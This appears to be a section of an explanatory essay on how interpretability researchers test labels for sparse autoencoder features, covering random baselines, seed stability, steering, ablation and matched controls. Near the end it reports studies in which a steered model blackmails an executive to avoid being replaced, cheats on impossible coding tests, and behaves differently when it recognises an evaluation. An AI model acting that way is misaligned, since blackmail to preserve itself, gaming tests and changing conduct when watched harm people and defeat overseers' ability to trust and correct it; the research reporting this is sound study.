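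Under a tighter limit, a minimum similarity of 0.95, a feature can reach a similarity of only about 0.31 with t. Scores fell from 0.73 to 0.68 for causal editing and from 0.66 to 0.64 for probing, so most of the performance doesn't depend on the extra freedom of the looser limit.

### How close is a match?

Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on another layer of Gemma and on Llama 3 8B, with three training runs for each system. Fully trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Saying that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs is therefore too strong for most of them, though many of the gaps are small. Three runs are also too few to show that the systems are equal where the test found no significant difference.

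Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, gives a rough guide to how large a gap between scores must be to be more than noise. He scored the same SAE five times, changing only the random choices made during scoring. From the spread, he calculated that two single scores need to differ by 0.016 on labels and 0.035 on single-feature probing to be reliably different. By this standard, the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 on labels is probably real, while the gap of the same size on probing could be noise. Korznikov and colleagues used a different SAE and scored only 200 features per system, so their margins may be wider.

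The value of the comparison is clearest on Llama 3 8B, where a version of the Frozen Decoder explained none of the variance in the activations and scored 0.50 on probing, the same as guessing. It still scored 0.485 on causal editing, only about 0.04 below the fully trained SAE's 0.527. Without this baseline, a reader might take 0.527 to mean that the SAE worked about half as well as it could.

### What a matching baseline shows about a label

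If a random system scores the same as a real one, we can't conclude from the score that the real one learned anything meaningful. The real system's labels may still be true. Even in the untrained Pythia model, "the word 'trainers'" is a correct label for the feature, because the feature is active on that word. But the label isn't evidence that the model had learned a concept of trainers.

All of Korznikov and colleagues' baselines also use activations from a trained language model, which have structure of their own. If Gemma has learned to represent French passages similarly to one another, even a random direction may be more active on French than on English, much as random directions in BERT had recognizable top-activating examples. A label such as "French text" could then be accurate and reflect something Gemma learned, even though the SAE had not learned to detect it. Among tens of thousands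 of random directions, some will also align with almost any given concept by chance.

If a baseline matches the SAE's average score, that score no longer supports the claim that the SAE has isolated a unit the model uses. The claim that a feature responds to French can still rest on tests of that feature with new French and English text. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods rather than a verdict against SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new type of SAE train all three baselines on the same data and report the gap on each metric.

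### Synthetic data with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, but researchers can generate artificial activations from features they choose. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. To produce each activation vector, they switched on about 20 of the directions at varying strengths and added them up. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time, matching how the data was generated.

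When every true feature was equally common, three of the types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations for each input, recovered 99.9%. The data therefore contained enough information to find the features, so the other three types failed because of how they learn.

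In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The most common 8% of features accounted for about 55% of all activations, which helps explain how an SAE can reconstruct so much while missing most of the true features. This is a concern for labels like "deception" because the property someone wants to monitor may be rare.

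The true features in this test switch on independently of one another, unlike those in real text, where "espresso" makes "coffee" more likely. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger test, *SynthSAEBench*, with correlated features and hierarchies, in which a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is. They also found that one type of SAE improved its reconstructions by exploiting the noise from overlapping directions, without learning the true features. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four types of SAE on this data, TopK again recovered the features best.

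TopK's success may not carry over to language models, because on Gemma its frozen versions stayed competitive with the fully trained one, as they did for the other types. Synthetic tests also can't check labels directly because, as Chanin points out, a label needs a concept that someone can put into words, which an artificial direction doesn't have.

Models trained on board games come closer to offering both a trained network and known answers, because researchers know where every piece is. Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues, which found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from models trained on chess than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs because its concepts are rare and closely tied to particular words, so even a random network passes on a lot of usable structure.

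### Whether separate training runs find the same features

If an SAE's features correspond to units that exist in the model, retraining the SAE should recover them. Each training run starts from random values set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds can learn substantially different features.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed, and measured how often each feature reappeared in the other SAEs. They counted a feature as reappearing if another SAE had a feature with a similar direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.7). On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few features were close to that average. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared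 in almost none.

Removing the stable features damaged both the SAE's reconstructions and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio the researchers chose because unstable features are active less often. The two groups' labels also differed. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" occurred in 4% and 32%. GPT-5 could identify a feature's group from its label alone with 88% accuracy.

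Features can be unstable without being noise. Suppose one run learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). No direction in one set has a similarity above 0.67 with any in the other, so no feature reappears under the 0.7 rule. But both sets span the same three-dimensional space. Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2, where the unstable features from different runs lay largely in the same region of the activation space, although the individual directions differed. A label for such a feature may describe its activations correctly, but another run would have divided the region differently and led to other labels.

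The features an SAE finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the smaller SAE, so it must have been missing information. Others could replace features it already had. The researchers also trained SAEs on the directions of other SAEs and found that features from a large dictionary often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one. They conclude that SAEs don't provide a unique and complete list of basic units, but that researchers can still choose a dictionary size that suits the task.

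In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They counted a feature as matching only if it had a one-to-one match in both the encoder and the decoder. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of matching features rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Label scores did not rise in the same way, and the SAEs trained on less data often scored higher than the reference. A good average label score therefore doesn't show that an SAE's features would also be found with more training data.

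Even 29% may make the method look better than it is. In two of the paper's three examples of matched features, the feature has the same number in both dictionaries. That would be extremely unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same random values, in which case some of the agreement could come from the shared start. The figure isn't directly comparable with Gerasimov and colleagues' 75%, because they held the data fixed and compared only decoder directions.

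### Why reappearance does not validate a label

Lamsiyah and colleagues write of features that "recurrence alone does not validate their meaning". Recurrence shows that multiple runs found the same direction, but a label is a claim about what that direction responds to or does. If ten runs all find the "coff" feature and a language model labels it "references to coffee" each time, the label is still wrong.

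A feature can also reappear without having been learned. Two Frozen Decoder SAEs with the same random starting directions would match perfectly by the 0.7 rule, because their directions never change. If the starting directions differ, agreement has to come from something the runs share, which includes the text as well as the language model. The token "trainers" has a consistent vector even in an untrained network, so separate SAEs trained on that network would probably keep finding it.

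Reappearance is most useful when researchers compare the labels as well as the directions. Ghosh and colleagues describe two matched features with moderate similarity (0.4 to 0.6). The label in the smaller-data SAE was about medical topics, and the one in the reference was about mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with similarity above 0.8, both labels described comparative adjectives and adverbs. When the directions match closely but the labels disagree, at least one label is probably inaccurate or incomplete, and researchers can find out which by testing both on new text.

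## Testing what a feature does by changing it

The tests described so far, which leave the network unchanged, can show when a feature is active. But someone who labels a feature "Golden Gate Bridge" usually means that it also makes the model write about the bridge. To test this, researchers change the feature while the model runs and compare the output with an ordinary run's.

### Steering, ablation and patching

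Most causal tests of SAE features make one of three edits to a layer's activation vector x. As before, dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is its activation:

- Steering adds some of the feature's direction, so x becomes x + a·dᵢ. The researcher chooses the strength a, which can be negative. A common variant, clamping, sets the feature to a fixed value c, so the amount added is c − fᵢ.
- Ablation removes the feature's contribution, so x becomes x − fᵢ·dᵢ.
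- Patching gives the feature the value it had in another run. If that value was gᵢ, x becomes x + (gᵢ − fᵢ)·dᵢ.

In the two-neuron layer used earlier to explain SAEs, Korean text produced x = (3, 4), and a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) had an activation of 5. Ablating that feature leaves (0, 0), and steering it with a = 5 gives (6, 8). If the feature's activation on some other text is 2, patching in that value gives (1.2, 1.6). The later layers then take the edited vector as input.

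An SAE never reconstructs x perfectly, so replacing x with an edited reconstruction would change more than the feature being edited. In their ablation experiments, Paulo and colleagues calculate the reconstruction error before the edit and add it back afterwards, so only the feature's contribution disappears.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known steering result comes from the 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet by Templeton and colleagues. They read the passages that most strongly activated one feature and saw that these were about the Golden Gate Bridge. They then had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well that label fit about 1,000 activating examples, from 0 (irrelevant to the text) to 3 (cleanly identifies the text). The strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments.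 The feature was also active on pictures of the bridge and on the first sentence of its Wikipedia article in several languages.

The researchers then clamped the feature to ten times its maximum activation in a conversation where it was normally inactive, and the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's public account of the work, *Golden Gate Claude*, describes replies that begin to focus on the bridge. The researchers also clamped a "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its maximum, and the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have.

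Templeton and colleagues call their steering results "compelling evidence" that their interpretations match how the model uses the features. They point out that they wrote the labels using only contexts where the features were active, then tested them in contexts where the features were inactive. This is a strength because the label could be used to predict the model's behavior in a new situation, and few other labels would have led anyone to expect the model to say it was a bridge.

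Still, the result doesn't show how the model uses the feature in ordinary conversations. An online critique, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, accepts that the feature corresponds to the bridge at very high activations. But it argues that, by Anthropic's own ratings, the bridge is irrelevant to a typical passage where the feature is active. It compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid", a name that describes only what water does in extreme cases.

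Templeton and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They expect very weak activations to mean little and say the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. This supports judging a feature's label by its strong activations, but ten times the maximum is far stronger than any activation they had observed.

### What a feature can cause and what it does cause

Suppose a feature's activation, a, is always between 0 and 3 on ordinary text. Only one later unit depends on it, and that unit outputs the larger of 0 and a − 5. The higher this output, the more the model writes about bridges.

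| Feature's activation | How it comes about | Later unit's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The feature is inactive or ablated | 0 |
| 3 | The strongest natural activation | 0 |
| 10 | Steering | 5 |
| 30 | Clamping to ten times the maximum | 25 |

In normal use, this feature has no effect on what the model writes. But a researcher who steers it to 10 will see text about bridges and may conclude that the model normally uses the feature to write about them. The experiment shows only that the feature can produce such text when steered.

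The steering result still shows that steering along this direction can make the network write about bridges, which may be enough for someone who only wants to control the model. It is less useful to an engineer who monitors the feature to predict when the model will mention a bridge, because the feature doesn't contribute to those mentions on ordinary text.

Real networks probably don't have such a clean threshold, but their later layers are still nonlinear, so a researcher can't calculate the effect of an activation of 3 by dividing the effect of 30 by ten. The researcher can instead steer the feature within its natural range and ablate it on text where it is naturally active. In the invented example, both tests would show no effect.

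Templeton and colleagues came closer to testing how a model ordinarily uses a feature when they edited one for errors in code, because, unlike in the bridge experiment, the feature was already active before the edit. They gave the model a Python function containing a misspelled variable name, which activates the feature. When they clamped the feature to minus five times its maximum, the model predicted the output that correct code would have produced. With a slightly different prompt, it rewrote the function without the bug, though they note that this depended on details of the prompt. But an SAE feature can't naturally fall below zero. Ablating the feature, which sets it to zero, would have shown what happens when it is absent.

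Very strong steering also has side effects. Suppose the steered feature's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with a second feature's direction. Adding 30 units along the first direction then adds 3 units along the second. If the second feature's natural maximum is also 3, later layers may respond as though it were fully active. Steering the first feature at a natural strength of 3 would add only 0.3 units along the second. Superposition makes such small overlaps normal, so some of a heavily steered model's behaviour may come from neighbouring features. Researchers can check for this by measuring behaviour that the label implies should stay the same, such as whether a model steered towards bridges can still do arithmetic.

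### Labels for inputs and labels for outputs

Even when a feature affects the output at natural strengths, a label based on the text that activates it may not describe that effect, because an SAE's encoder and decoder may need different descriptions.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in finance and business. Raising the feature's activation shifts the model's output towards war. Together, these findings suggest that the feature promotes the idea of war in business and social settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". The label "business competition" would describe the input accurately, but it would mislead someone who steered the feature to get text about market share.

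They compared labels written from top-activating examples with two kinds of output-based label:

- For vocabulary projection, they multiply the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final internal state into a score for each possible next token. A language model then writes a label from the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. This takes one calculation on the network's weights and doesn't require an intervention.
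- For token change, they raise the feature while the model processes 32 random prompts, and a language model writes a label from the tokens whose scores change most.

Every label went through two tests. In the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. A meaningless label would pass at most half the time. In the output test, text was generated while steering the labelled feature, and again while steering each of two random features. A judge model had to choose which of the three sets of text matched the label, so guessing would succeed 33% of the time.

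For one group of SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, the pass rates were:

| Label based on | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 56.6% | 49.2% |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1% | 56.5% |
| Token change | 44.7% | 54.9% |
| Top-activating examples and token change | 67.0% | 61.9% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points. Labels based on examples did better on the input test, while those based on outputs did better on the output test. Labels based on both did better than either kind alone on both tests.

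The contrast was stronger for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used labels from an existing project, which had written several candidate labels for each neuron and kept the one that best predicted its activations. These labels passed the input test 89.8% of the time but passed the output test only 39% of the time, not far above guessing.

The researchers compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 SAE features. The labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, the output-based label was a more general version of the input-based one, and for another 23 the two described different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. The comparison included only labels that had passed both tests, so these proportions may not hold for features in general.

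Output-based labels also helped the researchers find activating inputs that reading examples had missed. They took 1,850 features that a public database listed as "dead", meaning that no text in its sample had activated them. For each feature, they wrote about 1,600 prompts based on its output labels and the tokens it promoted or suppressed. In one type of SAE, 62% of the features activated on at least one prompt, compared with 9% in another. Some of these successes may have been luck, given the number of prompts tried per feature, but the features that activated were clearly not dead.

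### Intervention scoring

The output test gives each label a pass or a fail. The intervention scoring proposed by Paulo and colleagues measures how much more likely a label seems to a language model, called the scorer, after it has read text written under steering:

S = average of [log p(label | steered text) − log p(label | ordinary text)]

If the scorer gives the label "war" a probability of 1% after ordinary text and 4% after steered text, that pair contributes ln 4, or about 1.39, to the average. A score of zero means that, on average, steering made the label no more likely.

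Strong steering can produce high scores too easily. If an edit makes the model write "war war war" after every prompt, the effect is easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare edits of equal strength. They measure strength by the KL divergence between the steered model's next-token probabilities and the ordinary ones, and adjust the edit for each feature until the divergence is within about 10% of a chosen value. Gur-Arieh and colleagues control the strength of their steering in a similar way.

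For each feature, Paulo and colleagues took 40 passages that activated it and cut each one off at the first active token. They used ten passages to write a label and the other thirty to score it, letting the model continue each passage for up to eight tokens with and without steering. They therefore intervened where the feature was naturally active, unlike in the Golden Gate Bridge experiment. The steering still added to the natural activation, so the scores measure the effect of activating the feature more strongly than usual.

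They ran the method on an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Labels for the trained SAE scored higher than labels for a random SAE, and higher than the same labels shuffled among the features. These baselines are useful because SAEs with random parts can sometimes match trained ones on a causal benchmark, as the causal-editing results showed. Scores were higher in later layers, probably because those layers are closer to the output.

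In layer 32, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, which measure the accuracy of descriptions of a feature's inputs. Features with easily described inputs tended to have effects that were slightly harder to describe. This doesn't mean that a good description of a feature's inputs is a bad guide to its effects, because each feature had separate labels for its inputs and its effects. A researcher who discarded every feature with a low fuzzing score would lose some with clear effects, such as the one that makes the model write words about reputation. There was little correlation in the early layers, where intervention scores were low for all features. There was also little in the last layer, which Paulo and colleagues could not explain.

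### Causal relevance and causal role

A feature is causally relevant to an output if changing the feature changes the output. Its causal role is how it contributes to that output. A label is usually a claim about the feature's role, but many experiments show only that the feature is relevant.

Ablating a feature labelled "French text" supports the label only if it harms the model's predictions on French much more than on other languages. Suppose the ablation raises prediction error by 0.3 on French, but also by 0.3 on English and German. The feature then matters for French only because it matters for text in general. It might, for example, help keep the activations at a size the later layers can handle.

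Even a specific effect may fit several labels. If steering a feature makes a model write about espresso, the label could be "coffee", "hot drinks" or "Italian cafés". All three would often pass the output test used by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, because any of them is enough to distinguish the espresso text from passages produced by two unrelated features chosen at random. Replacing those two features with ones for tea and Italian food would make the test harder and more informative. Similarly, when Ronge and colleagues steered their supposed coffee features, they needed a prompt about a funeral to distinguish "coffee" from the spelling "coff".

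An experiment by Templeton and colleagues is a good example of a test in which rival labels predict different results. They found a feature that is active on the names of functions that add numbers, including functions that do so by calling another function. They asked the model for the output of a function that multiplied 1 by 2. The unmodified model answered 2. When they clamped the feature to five times its maximum, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

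The label "addition" predicts an answer of exactly 3. If the feature merely disrupted arithmetic, we would expect a wrong answer but have no reason to expect 3. Inputs of 2 and 2 would not have distinguished addition from multiplication, because both give 4.

Templeton and colleagues also calculated attributions, which estimate how much each feature contributes to an answer. When the unsteered model worked through code that used an addition function, this feature had one of the ten strongest attributions. This is evidence about what the feature does in normal use, so the label "addition" is better supported than the more famous label "Golden Gate Bridge". The main weakness in the case for "addition" is that they illustrate the steering effect with a single prompt and clamp the feature well outside its natural range.

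### When ablation changes nothing

Ablation is the most direct way to test whether a model needs a feature, but the model can compensate for the loss. Suppose a model's verdict is the sum of a feature, a, and a backup unit, b, where b is the larger of 0 and 3 − a. The backup is then active only when a is below 3.

In an ordinary run, a is 3 and b is 0, and the verdict is 3, all of which comes from the feature. If a researcher ablates the feature, a falls to 0 and b rises to 3, so the verdict is still 3 and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the feature had contributed nothing. The researcher can reveal its contribution by holding b at its ordinary value of 0 during the ablation, which makes the verdict fall to 0.

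Features can also be redundant without any backup switching on. If two features both have an activation of 3 and a later unit takes the larger of the two, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both changes the result. This could easily happen in a large SAE, where several features may have nearly the same label. Researchers can ablate such features as a group, but removing enough features will damage almost any output, so they need to compare the effect with that of removing an equally active group of unrelated features.

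### Controls matched to the variable

In September 2026, Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposed a general standard for this kind of comparison. He distinguishes four claims about a variable, such as which answer a prompt has suggested to a model:

- It is present if someone can recover it from the model's activations.
- It is attributed if a few of the model's components account for most of an effect connected with it.
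- It is perturbable if editing the place where it was found changes the output.
- It is causally used if the later computation depends on the variable's value.

None of the first three claims establishes the fourth. A component may matter for producing any fluent text, and almost any large edit will change something. Eftekharizadeh therefore pairs each experiment with a control that resembles it as closely as possible but carries no information about the variable. Only the difference between the two effects counts as evidence:

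specificity = effect of the real edit − effect of the control edit

Eftekharizadeh tested the standard by asking whether the computation behind a model's explanation of its answer depends on a cue that the explanation rarely mentions. Models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that a domain expert had concluded that the answer was a particular option, which was always wrong. In three models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, this cue raised the rate of choosing the named option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When the models had to explain their answers, they mentioned the expert only 0.4% to 6.4% of the time.

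He kept the answer the same and changed which wrong option the expert had named. This measured how much the cue itself affected the start of the explanation. He set the controls and pass marks before looking at the final test data.

In the first experiment, on attribution, the most important components recovered 2.42 times as much of the cue's effect as random components of the same kind from the same layers. That was on one set of questions. On the separate set used to decide whether the result was reliable, the ratio was 1.85, below the required 2.0. The effect was also too small compared with its variation between questions.

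The second experiment used patching, copying internal states from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This moved the output by 0.194, while copying states from a run in which the expert had named a different option moved it by 0.189. In a corrected version of the experiment, the difference between the two effects was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022. Nearly all of the effect came from inserting states from another run, whichever option they represented, so it is little evidence that the states carried the cue into the explanation.

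In the third experiment, he looked for directions in the activations that represented the cue. These directions explained 94% to 97% of the variance in how a model's state changed with the named option on new questions. He then removed the state's component along the relevant direction, or replaced it with the value it would have had under the other cue. He measured the effect on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the cue itself.

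He used two controls for these edits. One was a random direction drawn to match the general spread of the model's activations. The other came from the same fitting procedure, run after he had scrambled the labels for which option the cue named. The cue direction passed only if it had a clear effect and the control's effect was reliably less than half as large.

None of the three models passed. Qwen3-1.7B showed no clear effect. In Qwen3-8B, one of the edits had a detectable effect, but it was only about 0.01% of the effect of actually changing the cue. Llama 3.2 3B had the largest effect, at 0.28%, which clearly exceeded that of the random direction. But the direction fitted to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of the same effect, so most of it did not depend on having found the right direction for the cue. Many studies would have reported success after comparing against the random direction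 alone.

Eftekharizadeh then ran a fourth model, Llama 3.2 1B, which passed when he replaced the cue's component with its value under the other cue. The effect was 0.047% as large as the effect of actually changing the cue. He reports two problems. The edits along the cue direction were about three times as large as those along the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as those along the random one, so the size of the edits could explain the difference in their effects. Changing the cue also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer being explained, so the model may have responded to agreement rather than to the particular option.

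Eftekharizadeh takes these failed tests to mean only that causal use is "not established" by the route he tested. The explanations may still have used the cue. He edited the state at a single token but left the sentence about the expert in the prompt, so the model could have read the cue again from that sentence, much as a backup unit can replace an ablated feature. The experiments are better evidence of how easily a promising result can appear without the right control.

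His variables were not SAE features, but researchers could apply the same standard to SAE features. Clamping random features to ten times their maximum would be unlikely to make a chatbot claim to be the Golden Gate Bridge, so that steering result is probably specific to the feature and would count as evidence of what the feature can cause. To find out whether the model uses the feature, researchers could ablate it on ordinary passages about San Francisco and measure how much worse the model's predictions about the bridge become. For comparison, they would need to ablate an equally active feature for another landmark on the same passages, with edits of the same size.

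## Features labelled with psychological words

Labels such as "deception", "fear" or "aware of being tested" are easier to misread than a label such as "coffee", because they could describe the text the network is processing or something the network itself is doing.

### Three kinds of deception feature

A feature with the label "deception" could be any of these:

- A topic feature is active on text about deception, such as a dictionary entry for "lie" or an article on fraud.
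- A character feature is active when someone in the text is deceiving someone else, even if the text has no word for it.
- A feature for the model's own deception is active when the model misleads a user by contradicting information it has.

Top-activating examples rarely show whether a feature responds to the vocabulary of deception or to a character's act of deceiving, because a passage about a con man usually has both. A better test keeps the words the same and changes the facts around them, as in Ryle's example of the wink and the twitch. Suppose a husband in a story tells his wife that he was at the office all evening. In one version he was, and in the other he was at a casino. A feature that represents a character's deception should be active on his sentence only in the second version.

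As an example of the model's own deception, suppose a company instructs its chatbot to deny any merger. In one run, the instructions also mention a planned merger, and in the other they don't. When a user asks, the chatbot replies in both runs that no merger is planned, but the reply is a lie only in the first.

| Test text | Topic feature | Character feature | Feature for the model's own deception |
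|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary entry for "lie" | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Husband's false story, with no word for lying | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| Chatbot denies a merger it has read about | Inactive | Possibly active | Active |

The "possibly" is needed because developers train a chat model to write an assistant's replies, much as a novelist writes a character's lines, so the network might use the same feature for the assistant's lies and the husband's. Ablating the feature would then show whether the model depends on it when it deceives. If it does, the chatbot should deny the merger less often without the feature but still be able to define "lie".

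### Deception features and claims of consciousness

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) used deception features to investigate whether a model's claims to be conscious are a performance. They prompted Llama 3.3 70B to focus on focus itself and keep feeding its output back into its input, then asked whether it was subjectively conscious in that moment.

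Berg and colleagues steered features from SAEs available through Goodfire, an interpretability company. The features' labels include "Acts of deception and dishonesty", "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". Berg and colleagues don't report any test of when these features are active.

They reasoned that if the model was only playing a role when it claimed to be conscious, amplifying the features should produce more such claims. In each trial they steered two to four of the features together. But Llama claimed to be conscious in only 16% of 50 trials with the features amplified, compared with 96% of 50 trials with them suppressed. They write that, taken at face value, this implies that models may be role-playing when they deny having experiences.

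That conclusion holds only if the features track the model's own pretence, but the labels would equally suit features that track a topic or a character. Some of the amplified replies look like the work of a topic feature. In one, the model calls itself a machine "designed to maintain the illusion of awareness", and in another it calls its words a fabrication. A model pushed towards the subject of fakery might describe its own awareness as fake whether or not it had any. The plainer label "text about pretence" therefore also fits the 96% and 16% figures.

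The second piece of evidence comes from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model's answers were truthful 44% of the time with the features suppressed and 20% with them amplified. Suppression gave more truthful answers in 28 of 29 categories. The features clearly affect more than talk about consciousness, but this comparison doesn't show whether suppression made the model more truthful or amplification made it less so. Amplifying a feature that represents only the topic of deception could also produce more false answers.

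Berg and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. They repeated the steering after a prompt about Roman history, after a prompt about consciousness as a concept, and with no preliminary prompt. The model made no claims of experience in any of these conditions, so suppression doesn't simply make it answer "yes". Suppression also didn't make the model write more violent or sexual material, which might have happened if its safety training had been weakened in general. But they report no comparison with randomly chosen features, so it is unclear how much of the effect depends on the particular features they suppressed.

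A more direct test would record the features without steering them. If the model is pretending when it denies being conscious, a feature for its own pretence should be active during that denial and inactive when the model truthfully denies having eaten breakfast.

Berg and colleagues don't claim that current models are conscious. They also acknowledge that a model might imitate human descriptions of experience without representing this as role-play, in which case steering role-play features would not expose the imitation.

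### Emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, started with the labels and then looked for directions to match. They listed 171 words for emotions and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each, without using the word or its direct synonyms. They then averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion:

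vector for "desperate" = average over "desperate" stories − average over all emotions

They also removed the directions that varied most in emotionally neutral dialogues. This left one direction, called an emotion vector, for each word.

Choosing the label first avoids having to guess what a list of passages has in common, but the stories may share more than the label describes. Stories about desperate people, for example, probably also share debts and deadlines, and the average may include these too. The researchers acknowledge that the vectors probably still reflect some accidental properties of the stories.

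They therefore tested the vectors on other text. In one test, a user writes that they feel great, have just taken some Tylenol (paracetamol) and are no longer in pain, and asks for help getting more. When the researchers changed the dose from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers. Only one digit had changed, so the increase can't come from frightening vocabulary. The increase also doesn't match the user's stated mood. Thick description helps here because a researcher has to know what the dose means to think of this test.

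The team also investigated whose emotion the vectors represent. They wrote eight prompts in which the user's mood differed from the mood they expected in the reply, such as a cheerful plan to drive all night without sleep. The vectors' values just before the reply correlated strongly with their values during it (0.87), but only weakly with their values at the end of the user's message (0.11). The vectors seem to partly reflect the tone of what the model is about to write.

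In dialogues between two people with different emotions, the model used one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and a nearly perpendicular set for the other speaker's. The results were much the same when the researchers replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2". The model therefore appears to use the same emotion features for its assistant as for any other speaker, although the researchers can't rule out separate features for the assistant that they failed to find.

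They then looked for an emotion that persists when it isn't relevant to the current words. They trained a classifier on dialogues, including some in which a character hid an emotion or talked about something unrelated. On new dialogues of the same kinds, the classifier chose the correct emotion from 15 options between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, its activations were weak, and the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. They concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues and did not claim to have found a lasting emotional state.

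### What "desperate" adds

Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model with these vectors in two situations where it might misbehave. In one, an assistant at a company learns from emails that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In the other, the model has to write code that sums a list of numbers faster than is realistically possible. It can cheat with a formula that works only on evenly spaced numbers, which the tests use.

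| Steering | Blackmails the executive | Cheats on the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Each added steering vector was 5% as long as a typical activation vector. Across seven impossible coding tasks, the cheating rate rose from about 5% with steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with steering towards it.

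General disruption doesn't easily explain why edits of the same size had opposite effects. The label "bad mood" doesn't fit either, because steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail. But "running out of options" fits about as well as "desperate". In one coding transcript, the "desperate" vector became more active as the model's attempts failed, and less active once the cheat had worked. It was also active when the model noted, during a long programming session, how much of its token limit it had used.

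The transcripts don't show whether the "desperate" vector represents despair or pressure. Steering with it made the model's reasoning frantic in the blackmail scenario, but in the coding task the model cheated more without showing any visible emotion. Researchers could try to distinguish the two by making another vector from stories about people who are nearly out of time but enjoying themselves, such as game show contestants. If that vector increased cheating just as much, the pressure would matter more than the despair.

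The emotional label was still useful for deciding what to test. People associate desperation with extreme acts and calm with restraint, and the results matched both associations. The "surprised" vector became much more active when the model detected that a user had forgotten to attach a document. The researchers suggest a plainer reading of this vector, which is that it might respond broadly to violated assumptions.

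Their experiment on preferences shows how easily readers can infer too much from an emotional word. They had the model choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and gave each activity an Elo score, as used to rank chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71). Steering with "blissful" raised scores by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303.

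The result shows that the vectors affect stated preferences, which is also how the researchers describe it. It does not establish that bliss makes the model want things. The researchers applied the steering to the words describing an activity, which may have made the activity look more pleasant, and a model that tends to choose pleasant activities would then have chosen it more often.

*How emotions affect LLMs*, a comment on the work by Stanford's Luo Lab, suggests that it could allow a "kind of psychiatric monitoring and intervention" for language models. If activation of the "desperate" vector predicts cheating, an engineer could monitor it without deciding whether the model feels anything. But "psychiatric" suggests a patient with a lasting condition, and the search for a lasting emotional state found no good evidence of one. Luo Lab also says it is debatable whether these computations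 can teach us about those in brains. Sofroniew and colleagues say that their results don't imply that models have any subjective experience of emotion.

### Recognizing a test

The blackmail experiments had to use an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version was too aware of being evaluated to blackmail anyone in that scenario. A feature for "aware of being tested" would help researchers estimate what such a model would do if it took the situation to be real.

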